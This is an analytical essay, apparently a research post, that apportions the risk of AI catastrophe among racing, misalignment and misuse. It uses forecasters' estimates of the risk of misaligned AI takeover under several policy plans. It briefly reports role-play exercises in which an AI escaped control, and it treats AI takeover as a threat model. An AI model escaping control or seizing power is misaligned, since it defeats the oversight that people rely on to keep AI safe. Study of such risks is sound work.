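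If racing has its own 5% route, such as a war over data centres, its share stays above zero in every order and its average share rises to 37.3%, slightly below misalignment's 40.5%.

The results depend most on how strongly racing amplifies the other risks. In the fourth version, ending the race lowers the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment only from 20% to 16%, and from misuse only from 10% to 9%. Racing's highest share in any order drops to 15.9%, and misalignment has the largest share in every order. In the last two versions, racing doesn't amplify the other risks and can only cause a catastrophe directly. Changing the order then changes a cause's share by up to about nine percentage points when the risks are high and by less than one when they are low.

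The result therefore depends mainly on the assumption that racing multiplies the danger from the other two factors. The overall probability of a catastrophe has little effect on the range of racing's share. An analyst with time to research only one input should find out how much lower the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment would be without a race.

The original model also leaves out any effect of misalignment on racing. Kokotajlo describes about 100 exercises in which players take the roles of governments, companies and AI systems as superintelligence approaches. In about four of them, an AI escaped and the scare led to an international agreement to shut down most AI development. If such failures can stop a race, making AI reliable might prolong the race by preventing them.

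Suppose that removing misalignment speeds up the race enough to raise the chance of a catastrophe from misuse from 10% to 15%. The risk without misalignment is then 15%, so misalignment's own fraction falls from 64.3% to 46.4%. Racing, still at 51.7%, becomes the largest cause. The largest-first rule now removes racing first, then misalignment, then misuse, so a five-point change in one input raises racing's share under that rule from 0% to 51.7%. The same jump happens whenever the risk without misalignment is above 13.5%, because removing misalignment then leaves more risk than removing racing would.

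### Published estimates with and without a race

Forecasters have published the kind of estimates this calculation needs, at least for misalignment. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports estimates by Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's scenario. Lifland estimated the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under each of several courses the United States could take from early 2029. Subtracting each chance from 100% gives the risk of takeover.

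| Course taken | Risk of misaligned takeover | Reduction compared with racing |
|---|---|---|
| Plan D: race at nearly full speed | 75% | |
| Plan C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 60% | 20% |
| Plan C+: domestic regulation buys time | 55% | 27% |
| Plan B: sabotage China and spend the longer lead on safety | 50% | 33% |
| Plan A: verified slowdown agreed with China | 28% | 63% |

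The reduction from Plan D to Plan A is close to the invented one, in which ending the race cuts the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment by 60%, but the level of risk is nearly four times as high. Using 75% and 28% in place of 20% and 8%, and keeping the invented figures for misuse, gives a total risk of 77.5%. Racing's share then ranges from 0% to 60.6%, misalignment's from 34.0% to 96.8%, and misuse's from 3.2% to 12.9%. Racing now has its highest share when it is removed second, after misuse, because while misuse is still present, some of the futures that ending the race saves from a takeover end in a catastrophe from misuse instead.

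The pattern in the six orders also appears with these figures, so it is not peculiar to the invented inputs. But the figures are a much weaker measure of the effect of racing, because Plan A changes a great deal besides the competition. According to Hamamoto, Lifland expects safety work to get about 200 researcher-years in the race, and a million researcher-years and 200,000 times as much computing power in the slowdown. Plan A also requires developers to publish almost all their research. That openness would presumably cause some of the 47-point drop even if development went at the same speed.

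Plan B supports the same conclusion. It lowers the risk of takeover by a third without ending the rivalry, since one side sabotages the other to gain time for safety work. If racing means competition between states, Plan B involves more racing than Plan D. Its lower figure reflects how much time the leader has, which is related to racing but distinct from it.

Another difficulty is that Lifland's plans all begin in 2029, after years of competition have already shaped the companies, their methods and the chips they own. An attributable fraction compares the actual world with one in which developers had never raced. Comparing the plans therefore comes closer to measuring avoidable burden, and it would understate racing's attributable fraction if the earlier racing has already done some harm.

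The true R(none) would also differ from the risk under Plan D, because it would be an average over all the plans the future might follow. All five authors who gave odds consider Plan D the most likely, but they give it only a 25% to 50% chance, with 3% to 15% for Plan A and the rest spread over the alternatives. If Plan D and Plan A each had a 50% chance, for example, the actual risk of takeover would be 51.5%, and guaranteeing the slowdown would remove 46% of it instead of 63%.

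Greenblatt, who also co-wrote the scenario, had published a similar comparison earlier. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and at 75% with almost no effort on safety. The differences between the two cases would then account for 91% of the risk in the second. But Greenblatt ranks the plans by how much political will there is for safety, and a developer with no rivals could also neglect it. Attributing the whole difference to racing would therefore include risk that comes from negligence.

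The forecasters also disagree widely, and no refinement of the method could resolve that. According to Hamamoto, their estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover run from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt) under the race, but only from 70% to 81% under the slowdown. The slowdown would therefore remove between 67% and 79% of the risk of takeover on Kokotajlo's figure for the race, and between 33% and 58% on Greenblatt's. Almost all the disagreement over racing's share comes from how dangerous they think the race is.

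Even a single forecaster's estimates can vary. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo cites a risk of total catastrophe under Plan A of roughly 15%, although the authors' range for that plan implies at least a 19% risk of takeover. The two figures may measure slightly different risks. Lifland says he has little confidence in the precise estimates but much more in the conclusion that Plan A is a good deal safer than the race.

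Most of the role-playing exercises begin with rivals a few months from automating AI research, but about ten begin with the United States and China having already agreed informally to slow down. Comparing how often each version ends in disaster would be a poor way to estimate R with and without racing. The person playing the AI systems decides whether they are misaligned, so the results would mostly reflect what the players already believed. The exercises can suggest how people might behave. For example, Kokotajlo reports that players tend to put AI in charge of more and more in order to beat one another.

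### The missing estimates for misuse

Lifland's figures cover only takeover by misaligned AI, so the two inputs for misuse must come from elsewhere. The closest published pair comes from the biosecurity forecasts, which imply that 76% of the epidemic risk in the scenario with powerful AI help (0.95 of the 1.25 percentage points) would be absent without that help. But this is the effect of AI on biological risk, and the calculation requires the effect of racing on misuse. The forecasters did not say how likely companies would be to adopt the safeguards with and without a race.

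Racing surely accounts for less than nine tenths of the misuse risk that depends on AI. Its share would be close to nine tenths if racing companies never adopted the safeguards and companies keeping to a coordinated pace always did, because misuse would then add 0.95 points with racing and 0.1 without, excluding the 0.3% that does not depend on AI. But part of the protection comes from laws on DNA orders, which a government could pass during a race. The misuse and takeover risks also aren't directly comparable. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths in a single year is terrible but less severe than a takeover of the world, and the misuse risk is an annual chance, while the takeover risk covers the whole transition to superintelligence.

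The baseline has also changed. Most of the experts expected AI to match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then found that an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025. The experts' estimate for a world with that ability was 1.5%, five times their baseline. But the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters later lowered their estimates slightly, after seeing a randomized trial of how much AI helped people with laboratory work.

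Misuse also includes more than biology. Using AI to seize control of a country would be misuse, and Kokotajlo ranks such concentration of power as a more serious concern than misuse by weak actors. Lifland's estimates give a hint of how large the remaining dangers could be. Under Plan A, the chance of avoiding takeover is 72% but the chance of a great future is only 42%, so about 42% of the futures without a takeover still fall short. Under Plan D, the chances are 25% and 10%, so 60% fall short. The shares that fall short set a ceiling on misuse, which is lower without a race (Plan A) than with one (Plan D). But a future can fail to be great in many ways that involve neither misuse nor a catastrophe, so the true inputs could be far below the ceiling.

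A slowdown might not reduce misuse. Plan A would make AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. This could spread dangerous knowledge to people who want to do harm, although inspectors would be watching most of the chips. Suppose that ending the race raised the risk of a misuse catastrophe from 10% to 12%, and the other invented inputs stayed the same. Racing's share would be 32.0% if it were removed first and 42.9% if it were removed after misuse alone. If it were removed after misalignment alone, its share would be −7.1%, because ending the race would raise the remaining risk from 10% to 12%.
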